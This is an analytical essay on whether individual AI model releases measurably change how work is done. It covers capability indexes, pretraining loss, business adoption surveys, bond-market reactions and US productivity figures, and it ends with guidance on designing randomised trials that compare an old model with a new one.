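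The estimates for one company in one year include factors of 1.9 for progress on the index, 8 for lines of code, about 10 for researchers' speed and 52 for a test of training code. They are compatible because each measures something different, but a company could quote any of them as "the speed-up" in a launch announcement. The largest figures come from the narrowest tasks. METR found that, even at Anthropic, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

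### Pretraining loss

An index rates the finished model, while pretraining loss rates it at an earlier stage, when it is learning to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The loss is the average of −ln q on text kept out of training, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. If the model gives the right token a typical probability of 40%, its loss is 0.92, and at 42% it is 0.87.

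OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss and other measures to limit how fast they advance. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning companies use after pretraining to teach models to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

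To show what it misses, Kaplan compared the loss of several older models with their AECI. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
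| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnets predicted text almost equally well, but the last scored ten points higher than the first on the index. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 was 15.5 points at the same loss. Someone tracking only the loss would have missed both improvements.

GPT-4.5 and o3 rank in opposite order on the two measures. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, but it is clearly behind on the index, where it scores 12 points less. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so GPT-4.5's lead in loss equals more than a year of progress at that rate.

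Since February 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. This does not show that the models are becoming useful seven times as fast. METR's index estimate for all developers together rose by a factor of only 1.4, although it covers a different set of models.

Companies can also change the loss without changing what the model can do. Kaplan notes that the training recipe and the format of the test both affect the loss. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic's loss can't be compared with OpenAI's because each company uses its own data and units. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

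### Why neither yardstick measures a change in work

For someone choosing a model, the index is the better guide of the two because it includes what the model learned in reinforcement learning. But it isn't measured in working time and, like a time horizon, it leaves out the time people spend on briefing and checking. It also doesn't show whether the new model improved on their particular task. The index consists largely of well-specified tasks, and METR regards the link to broader, messier work as uncertain.

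Anthropic's own figures show only a loose connection between the index and how research is done. The index rose ten points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Claude still led less than 1% of the research in February 2026, a year after 3.7 Sonnet came out. Over the next six months, the index rose by about 15 points, based on the trend of 29 points a year that dprkay uses, and Claude's share rose to 26%. The second index gain was about 1.5 times the first, but the change in Claude's share was at least 25 times as large.

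The index would look the same whether the threshold view or the gradual view is correct. The threshold explanation is that by 2026 many research tasks were close to the point where staff could leave them to Claude, and the gradual explanation is that staff had spent another year learning to use agents and building tools around them.

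## Company and national figures after major releases

Few organisations have as much reason as Anthropic to reorganise around a new model. To find out whether ordinary firms do so, economists look for a change in trend in data covering thousands of firms or a whole country.

### ChatGPT in November 2022

The clearest change in trend follows the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ramp, which provides payment cards to companies, uses their spending to estimate what share of them pay for AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), that share jumped in the months after the launch. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites research that also found a sudden rise in new AI-related businesses in 2023. But ChatGPT was a new product as well as a new model, and anyone with a web browser could try it.

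In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) used the launch date to look for effects on pay and jobs. They took monthly US survey data from January 2010 to August 2025 and ranked occupations by exposure, measured as the share of an occupation's tasks that appeared in a sample of several million requests to Claude. They compared each occupation in the more exposed half with a weighted average of less exposed ones, choosing the weights so that earnings or unemployment had followed a similar path before the launch. This method, synthetic difference-in-differences, is a variant of the one Hua used.

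On average, weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by $89 more than in the comparison (in 2010 prices), while unemployment rose by a negligible 0.2 percentage points. An ordinary difference-in-differences gave a similar earnings figure of $96, but a 1.2-point rise in unemployment. Chen and colleagues do not trust that rise, because unemployment in the two halves had been moving differently long before ChatGPT's release.

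The $89 may well be too high. Until April 2024, the survey recorded everyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning that amount. It then began recording top earners as earning the average for the highest-paid 3%, which raises measured pay in well-paid occupations. Exposed occupations are better paid, and their earnings rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues mention the change but describe no correction for it. In the raw figures, weekly earnings rose after ChatGPT's release by about $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and about $60 in the other half, a gap of about $45.

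Other researchers disagree even about the direction of the effects. Chen and colleagues cite a Danish study that found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and a study of US payroll records that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6%. The period after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 also includes GPT-4, four generations of Claude and GPT-5, so the estimate is for the arrival of language models in general.

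### Eight times the use from the same models

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranks the company's business customers each month by tokens generated per active user. In January 2026, firms in the top 10% generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms near the middle. By June the ratio had risen to 8.3, although both groups could use the same models.

If a release had raised every firm's use by the same proportion, the ratio would have stayed at 2.6. Instead, the growth factor at the top was about 3.2 times as large as in the middle. Access to better models cannot explain that difference, because every firm had it. Better models may still have been necessary, since the gap would have widened in the same way if the models of spring 2026 made it worthwhile to hand over longer tasks and only some firms were ready to do so.

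Some of the difference is in how firms set up their agents. In a given week, 21% of active users at the leading firms used plugins, which can connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. The figures for skills, which are reusable instructions for an agent, were 19% and 3%. An agent cannot prepare a sales proposal from customer records it cannot access, however capable the model is.

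But the ratio exaggerates the difference in useful work. OpenAI reselects the top 10% each month, so the leading firms in June were not necessarily the same as in January. Agents also generate far more text than chatbots, so a firm can climb the ranking by running agents on work of little value. OpenAI cautions in *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* that tokens are not a direct measure of business value.

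*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) contains a better sign of a common cause. The number of tokens generated for ChatGPT Enterprise customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of the growth came from firms that already had the product in June. In early 2026, growth accelerated at the same time among all customers, however long they had used the product. If firms had simply been getting used to it, usage at those that joined in early 2024 would have accelerated well before usage at those that joined in 2025.

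The increase in tokens could have come from that winter's new models, a change to the product, or a tendency of newer models to write more in response to the same request. ChatGPT generated most of the additional tokens, and Codex, a coding agent, generated only a small part. By June, however, Codex generated 64% of the tokens. Lawyers took it up months after programmers did. Between February and the summer, its weekly users grew fivefold in engineering departments and 108-fold in legal departments, which presumably started from very few.

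Chatterji and colleagues also looked at which US public companies bought ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024 and 2025. Buyers tended to be larger, and by 2021 they had spent more per employee on management, marketing and other overheads. This fits the idea that a firm needs some organisational capacity before it can use AI well. But the link with overheads was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, when the researchers excluded technology companies and other research-heavy sectors.

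OpenAI has a commercial interest in these findings because it earns more when customers generate more tokens, and executives who believe their rivals are pulling ahead are likely to buy more. All five researchers behind the working paper are OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Chanoi (2026) adds in *Navigating the research on AI’s impact on work* that private usage data covers only people who chose a particular product, and that outsiders cannot replicate the results without access to the data.

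### Official surveys of AI use

The US Census Bureau has less reason to exaggerate. Every two weeks, it surveys businesses on whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The table combines figures from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Period | What the question covered | Businesses using AI |
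|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Autumn 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| Mid-November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| Early October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

The Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use on 17 November 2025, a week before Opus 4.5 came out. The new wording added about seven points to reported use, more than the previous two years of growth. Someone who plotted these figures without reading the questions would see AI use jump just as the model was released.

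Under the new wording, the share did not jump that winter, staying between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. It did not change significantly even in the information sector, which includes software companies. Growth then rose from about half a percentage point a month before May to about one point a month between May and October. This could be a delayed response to the previous winter's agents, but a dozen later releases, falling prices or word of mouth could explain it equally well.

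AI use has risen faster among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) charts the share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI. It rose steadily from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October. He averages six surveys at a time to reduce noise, which would spread any sudden change over 12 weeks.

The Census Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, three weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. To comply with an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. If the share moves in November, it will be hard to tell whether the model or the new name caused the change.

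Even with constant wording, a yes-or-no question about AI use would miss changes among companies that already use it. A software company that used a chatbot in November and had agents writing half its code by February would answer yes both times, while a bakery that first tried a chatbot in February would count as a change.

Allen reports from a survey of individual workers that 41% of the US workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. The fastest quarterly growth came between August and November, after the release of GPT-5 but before Opus 4.5. This may reflect GPT-5 itself or the automatic switch to thinking models that came with it. However, the survey had asked the question only since August 2024, so there were few other quarters to compare.

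In Ramp's data, the share of firms paying Anthropic rose steadily from 2024, then much faster in early 2026, at about the time Willison and Karpathy describe. It overtook OpenAI's share, which had levelled off. The share of firms paying for any AI kept rising steadily over the same period, so much of Anthropic's growth probably came from firms that added a second supplier or switched from another one. The figures do not cover how much each firm used AI, so they cannot show whether its staff also began to hand over more work.

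Most firms surveyed about AI's effects report none. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI, 94.6% had given the same answer. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, although 69% of the firms used AI. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years.

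Executives may not notice a gain if it only makes their staff's work easier, and those in the survey used AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. But they would be unlikely to miss an effect large enough to reorganise a firm. The survey was conducted too early to capture much of what happened in 2026.

### What investors expected

Financial markets react faster than firms. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; latest version July 2026) examined US government bonds around each of 30 days when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields, the annual returns investors get from holding the bonds, fell around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points.

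To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Falls as large as the real ones were rare in a window of 15 trading days on either side of the date (p = 0.04 after correcting for testing many bonds). In a window twice as long, the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13).

They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their expected date for general artificial intelligence earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around those 17 releases, so investors seem to have been responding to news about AI.

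It is less clear what investors concluded from the news. In standard theory, people who expect to be much richer save less, which pushes yields up. A higher risk of human extinction would have the same effect, because there is less point in saving. Falling yields could therefore mean that investors expected slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations, such as AI enriching people who save a lot or making government debt safer.

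The effect of any one release is impossible to isolate because the windows overlap. There were 16 release dates in 2025 alone, and an average trading day that year fell within the longer windows of about four releases. Dropping two or three dates can also make the result statistically insignificant. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which builds on this work, finds that yields move in the opposite direction after the release of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The combined effect of all releases may therefore be smaller.

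Changed working practices cannot have caused these price movements, because yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when only the developers and a few outside testers had the model. Investors were trading on what they expected AI to do over the coming decades.

The same applies to share prices. Software companies' shares fell in February 2026 after Anthropic launched a new product, but a share can lose value before any customer leaves. Suppose a software company makes a steady profit, and investors discount future profits at 8% a year. If they come to believe that AI will reduce its profits by a tenth from the sixth year onwards, the company's value today falls by 6.8%. If they turn out to be wrong, the price recovers without any customer having done anything differently.

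A fall in a company's share price can still affect how people work if it pushes managers to cut staff or buy AI tools. The managers would be responding to investors' opinion of a release, and this could happen even if the model were no use to the company.

### Why firms take years to adjust

Economists have seen slow adjustment before, most famously with electricity. Many factories first replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor, changed nothing else, and gained fairly little. They even kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The large gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and could arrange them in the order of the work.

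The changes to the building and the workflow are examples of complementary investment, which is whatever else a firm has to pay for before a new technology is worth much. For AI agents, this might include cleaning up data, writing automatic tests, retraining staff and deciding who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. None of this comes with the model, and it takes time away from ordinary work, so a firm may put it off until a quiet period.

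This investment can make productivity look worse at first. If a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to redesign its processes for two years, it pays for the same hours but serves fewer customers, so its measured output per hour falls by about 5%. The redesigned processes are valuable, but the statistics mostly do not count them as output. If the redesign then raises output to 10% above its original level, measured productivity jumps, although the work behind the jump was done earlier. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the dip followed by a rise. If a release led thousands of firms to start such a redesign, its first visible effect on national productivity could be negative.

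AI companies make a similar argument. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) says that much of the value of technologies from steam engines to semiconductors came after firms had found ways to use them at scale. The history is sound, but the argument is convenient for a company selling AI because it can excuse any disappointing result. It would be more convincing with evidence that firms that completed their redesign early are now more productive than similar firms that did not. OpenAI's usage figures measure how much AI a firm uses, so they do not show what the firm gets from it.

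### US productivity in 2026

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau revised this to 2.4% in December, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The average since 1947 is 2.2%.

The figure for the quarter alone was more striking. The Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate, an annual growth rate of 3.6%. The revised estimate was 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Fable 5 came back on the first day of that quarter, but the timing doesn't show that it caused the growth, because quarterly productivity swings widely for ordinary reasons. When sales rise, for example, firms often serve the extra customers with their existing staff.

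Even a very successful release would have too small an effect to see in national productivity figures. Suppose a new model immediately makes the workers who produce 2% of national output 10% more productive in everything they do. That is far more than any study has found for a single upgrade, and it ignores the bottlenecks that limit gains on whole projects. National output per hour would rise by 0.2%. If the whole gain arrived within one quarter, it would add 0.8 points to that quarter's annualised growth rate, less than the December revision of 1.3 points. Over a full year, it would add 0.2 points, less than the 0.3-point revision from 2.1% to 2.4%.

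More precise statistics would not solve the problem, because there is nothing to compare the country with. Hua could compare developers who lost Fable 5 with others who had never used it, but when a company releases a model across most of the world on the same day, no similar economy goes without it. Other flagship models also come out in the same quarter, so their effects are hard to separate.

National figures are better suited to detecting the combined effect of many releases. If Merali's saving of 8% a year applied to a tenth of all the hours people work, it would raise productivity growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year, which economists would notice within a decade. Productivity growth has risen by that amount, from 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle to 2.3% in the current one. But the current cycle began at the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot account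 for all of the increase.

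## How to test whether a new model changes the work

A firm can give a new model to some of its teams while the others keep the old one, which national statisticians cannot do. Before it starts, it has to decide what to count, because the same change can look large or small depending on which tasks it compares.

### Three kinds of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the speed or value of someone's work. METR distinguishes three kinds. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could now do the work they did before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer people's current work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth once they have changed how they spend their time.

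In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but makes no difference to documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each, and so writes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33% on old tasks. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50% on new tasks.

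The uplift in value is between 33% and 50%, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for a shortage of documents. If the day's value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, or by 41%. The gap between the estimates widens when AI helps more. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

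Uplift on old tasks is the lowest because it leaves out the benefit of moving time to tasks that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks is the highest because it counts the full time each new task would have taken without AI, even if nobody would have spent that long on it. This order depends on people knowing where AI helps them and dividing their time accordingly. The developers in METR's first trial might not have done so, since they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

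METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) describes how one of its authors began building personal apps with Claude Code once Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Cursor and Claude Opus 4 had already reduced the time such apps took, but not enough to make them worthwhile for him. The time needed to build an app fell from months to minutes, yet he gained only modestly because he had hardly bothered with such apps before. His behaviour still changed abruptly at one release, as the threshold view predicts.

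A team can report a large speedup when the value of its work has risen much less. Suppose someone spends seven hours of an eight-hour day on their usual work, at their usual speed, and uses the last hour to have an agent build a dashboard. The dashboard would have taken 40 hours by hand and is worth about as much as two hours of ordinary work. The whole day's work would have taken 47 hours without AI, so the person is nearly six times as fast on this new mix of tasks. But the day's work is worth nine hours of ordinary work instead of eight, a gain of 12.5%.

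METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in them. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times the time the staff actually spent. METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on each person's true gain. One staff member would not have done 3.5 of eight sampled pull requests without AI, and those made up about 47% of the estimated time for the eight.

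A firm that wants to know how much value a new model adds should therefore ask about that directly. In its 2026 survey, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, equally skilled but without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR recommends putting such questions to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge more soberly than the people doing the work.

### Where the two views disagree

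The gradual view and the threshold view make different predictions about what happens when a firm changes models.

| | Gradual view | Threshold view |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | Roughly in proportion to the gain in capability | Nothing for many gains, then a sudden change |
| Tasks affected | Most tasks, a little | Mainly tasks near the limit of what the model can do |
| Upgrades that matter | Nearly all, slightly | A few, clearly |
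| If the firm withdraws the model | People keep most of their new habits | People take tasks back, if the remaining model is below the threshold |

Suppose a team has three kinds of six-hour task and, as in the earlier example, handing one to an agent saves time once the agent succeeds more than 55% of the time. The old model succeeds on 25%, 50% and 75% of them, and the new model raises each rate by ten points, to 35%, 60% and 85%. On the threshold view, the team starts to hand over the middle kind and changes nothing else. On the gradual view, there is no reason to expect a bigger change in the middle kind than in the others, and how long the team has practised with agents matters more than which model it has.

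The example also shows why a study should record behaviour and time separately. The new model saves about half an hour on each task of the middle kind, where behaviour changes completely. It saves an hour on each task that the old model could do 75% of the time, even though behaviour doesn't change there because the team was already handing those tasks over.

Many results fit both the gradual view and the threshold view. Under the gradual view, we should expect no change from any single upgrade, and under the threshold view, no change from most upgrades. A smooth rise in total use also fits both, because individual workers may switch suddenly but at different times.

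Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attempted such a test. Anthropic reasoned that if autonomy depended only on capability, the time Claude Code works without stopping should jump at each release. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly across releases, including that of Opus 4.5, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. The smooth rise is some evidence that change is gradual, but running time is a poor measure because a better model may finish the same job sooner. The figure also fell after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, so it partly reflects who was using the product.

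A delayed change is no easier to interpret. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) describes a study of developers at 500 companies that used Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. When better models arrived, developers first did more work of the same difficulty, and moved on to more complex requests only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, low-complexity messages rose by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%, and most of the high-complexity increase came in the last six weeks. The delay could mean that people needed time to discover that the model had crossed a threshold, or that learning and reorganising were driving the change all along. The study had no group that kept the old models, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

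Supporters of the threshold view can explain any null result by saying that the release did not cross the threshold, so nobody can refute the view unless those supporters say beforehand where the threshold is.

### A study that could separate them

Random assignment matters because people who choose a new model differ from people who don't. Hua pooled public pull requests from seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026 and found that those naming Opus 4.8 were merged 2.6 percentage points more often than those naming Fable 5, the stronger model. When Hua compared pull requests from the same developer and project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. A leaderboard based on the pooled figures would therefore have mostly reflected differences between developers.

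Software companies already run randomised comparisons of models. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, describes how they test the model that suggests edits as a developer types. They randomly assign a small fraction of users to the current version or a candidate, and name the target measures in advance. They also name "guardrails", measures that must not get worse, such as how much accepted code the user keeps. Most experiments last one or two weeks.

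Their results show why both groups need the same product. With the model unchanged, stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing cut the number of dismissed suggestions by 22.4%. The model the teams chose raised dismissals by 12.2% when they changed nothing else. When they also made four changes to the editor, dismissals fell by 10.1%, though that fall is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A firm that changed the editor and the model together could credit the model with an improvement that came from the editor.

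The experiments also suggest that benchmarks cannot replace live tests. Across 20 completed experiments, researchers found no statistically significant link, after correction, between a candidate's benchmark scores and its live results, although 20 is too few to rule out a useful link. Jain, however, says in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that rankings from a benchmark built from Cursor's own coding requests match developers' experience more closely than those from public benchmarks. Cursor still runs controlled experiments on live traffic, because some output satisfies a grader but works badly for the developer.

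To separate the two views, a firm would have to randomise whole teams, since colleagues share code, instructions and review duties. Half the teams would get the new model and the rest would keep the old one, with the same product, price, speed and usage limits. Ideally, the product would hide the model's name. The two groups should also have similar experience with agents. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

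The teams would choose their own tasks, because a change in what people attempt is one of the main things to look for. Before starting each task, including those they did themselves, they would write down how long it would take a skilled person. A language model can estimate this afterwards from transcripts, but in METR's check its estimates typically matched people's only to within a factor of two to three. At a factor of 2.5, a six-hour task could be estimated at anything from 2.4 to 15 hours, which would make a sharp threshold look like a gradual change.

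Before the trial, the firm would fix the supposed threshold by running both models on a sample of past work and timing the briefing and checking. From these figures it could calculate the success rate at which each kind of task becomes worth delegating, and list the kinds where only the new model reaches that rate. If the threshold view is right, delegation should rise sharply for tasks on the list and hardly at all for the others. If it rises by similar amounts on and off the list, or rises equally in both groups of teams over the months, the gradual view explains the result better.

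A trial of one or two weeks would end before most of this could happen, since Cursor's users took four to six weeks. Early results can also overstate the change. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, the longest runs with Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes while people were first trying it, then settled near 90, within the range of Opus 4.6. Three months is a more sensible minimum. At the end, the firm could move half of the new-model teams back to the old model for a month, to see whether they take back the tasks they had been handing to the new one.

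### Outcomes with room to move

Hua's merge rate started too close to 100% to rise much, so a trial needs measures that can go up as well as down. One is the share of agents' work accepted unchanged by a reviewer who didn't run the agent and doesn't know which model did the work. For many teams, this share would start low enough to rise if the new model were better.

Another measure is the size of the tasks people hand over. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimate how long an experienced person would need to complete each request made to Codex. Between January and June 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request for more than eight hours' work grew nearly tenfold. But a user counts after a single such request, even if Codex fails at it, so a firm should also record what share of all its work people hand over in large pieces and how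 much of that work reviewers accept.

The firm should divide total time, including briefing, checking and repair, by the amount of accepted work. Otherwise a model that writes faster but whose output takes longer to review will look like an improvement. The team should label Cadillac tasks separately, and can identify them by asking whether anyone would have done the task with the old model.

Staffing is the slowest measure to change and the hardest to dismiss. Few firms will cut or add jobs during a three-month trial, but they may stop using a contractor, leave a vacancy open or take on a project they would otherwise have refused. Managers can record these decisions as they make them. With a handful of teams in each group, there will be far too few decisions for a statistical test, but they would show whether anyone trusts the new model enough to plan around it.

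### How many tasks a firm needs

Suppose a firm wants to know whether a new model succeeds more often on its own tasks. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent tasks per model is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' success rates. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

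| Success rate, old model to new | Tasks needed per model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | about 1,600 |
| 50% to 60% | about 390 |
| 50% to 64% | about 190 |
| 50% to 75% | about 60 |

The rise to 64% comes from the earlier example of a doubled time horizon. Detecting the rise to 54% expected from a typical release would take about 2,400 tasks per model.

Running the same 60 tasks over and over does not produce 1,600 independent ones, because agents usually get the same result each time. Tasks from the same person are not independent either. In Hua's data, 42% of the variation in whether a pull request got merged lay between developers. If a trial assigns each developer to one model and collects 20 tasks from each, a correlation of that size multiplies the required number by

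1 + (20 − 1) × 0.42 ≈ 9

Detecting the five-point gain would then take about 14,400 tasks from 720 developers per model, and the 25-point gain about 540 tasks from 27 developers. Randomly choosing the model for each task avoids this, because it compares developers with themselves, and would cut the 1,600 tasks to around 900. That makes it the efficient way to test whether the model is better. But people who cannot know which model they will get next have no reason to reorganise their work around the better one, so only randomising by team can show whether the model changes practice.

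Before starting, the firm should consider whether the result would justify the time spent on the test. At 1.2 hours per check, as in the six-hour example, testing for a five-point gain by checking 1,600 tasks from each model takes 3,840 hours, about two years of one person's work. For a team that already hands over such tasks, that gain saves half an hour per task. At 200 tasks a year, the team would need 38 years to recover the time spent on the test. Testing for the 25-point gain takes 144 hours of checking, and moving from doing the tasks by hand to handing them over at 75% success saves about two hours per task. The team recovers the testing time in about four months.

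*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recommends planning a comparison around the smallest difference that would change a decision. In its tests, six coding agents ran three times each on several models. On four of the six model set-ups, the gap between the best and worst agents' averages was about as large as the gap between a typical agent's own best and worst runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2% improvement takes nine runs of each agent, even on a fixed benchmark.

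For most releases, it is not worth a firm's while to run a formal test for a difference of a few points. The firm can choose between models on price, speed and convenience, and keep 60 or so varied tasks from its own work to use when a large gain seems possible. If a new model does not look clearly better on those tasks, the gain is probably not large, and the firm can compare again after several more releases, when smaller gains may have added up. If a firm does the same kind of task many thousands of times a year, however, even a five-point gain may repay the cost of a formal test.

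### What gets in the way

METR's second developer trial broke down because some developers did not want to work without AI. Comparing two models is easier on participants, since everyone keeps an agent. But if the new model has crossed a threshold, people assigned the old one may save the tasks best suited to the new model until after the trial, or use it through a private account. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, which would improve compliance but leave too little time for habits to change.

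A firm could instead measure this reluctance in money. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical and employees don't receive most of the value of their work. A more informative version would offer team managers extra budget to stay on the old model for a month, and make some of those who accept go through with it. The amount they ask for would show how much the newer model is worth to them.

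People may also ignore a tool they have been given. Hua cites a field experiment at one company in which only 44% of the developers who were offered an AI coding tool adopted it within 29 weeks. At that rate, a five-point effect among users becomes 2.2 points across the whole group, and the trial needs about five times as many tasks to detect it. Making the assigned model the default avoids most of this problem.

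Running several agents at once makes the usual time records unreliable. Someone who supervises three agents for two hours may log two hours against each of three tasks, or six hours in all. Running agents in parallel is already common among heavy users. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point each week. Cursor found that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the top tenth. In its transcript study, METR counted each ten-minute window of a person's activity only once, however many agents were working. A trial can do the same and compare each team's total hours with its total accepted work, without timing individual tasks.

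The hardest obstacle is that AI developers replace their models before a three-month trial can finish. At Anthropic's pace in early 2026, about three new flagship models would come out in that time. A firm may not want half its teams to go without all of them just to test a model that is no longer the best.

One way round this is to randomise how long teams wait for each release, instead of which model they get. For a year or more, some teams would get every release on the first day and the others would get it three months later. If a release crosses a threshold, the early teams should start giving the model a new kind of task soon after they get it, and the late teams should do the same about three months later. If practice depends mainly on learning and reorganisation, both groups should change how they work at about the same pace, whichever model they have.
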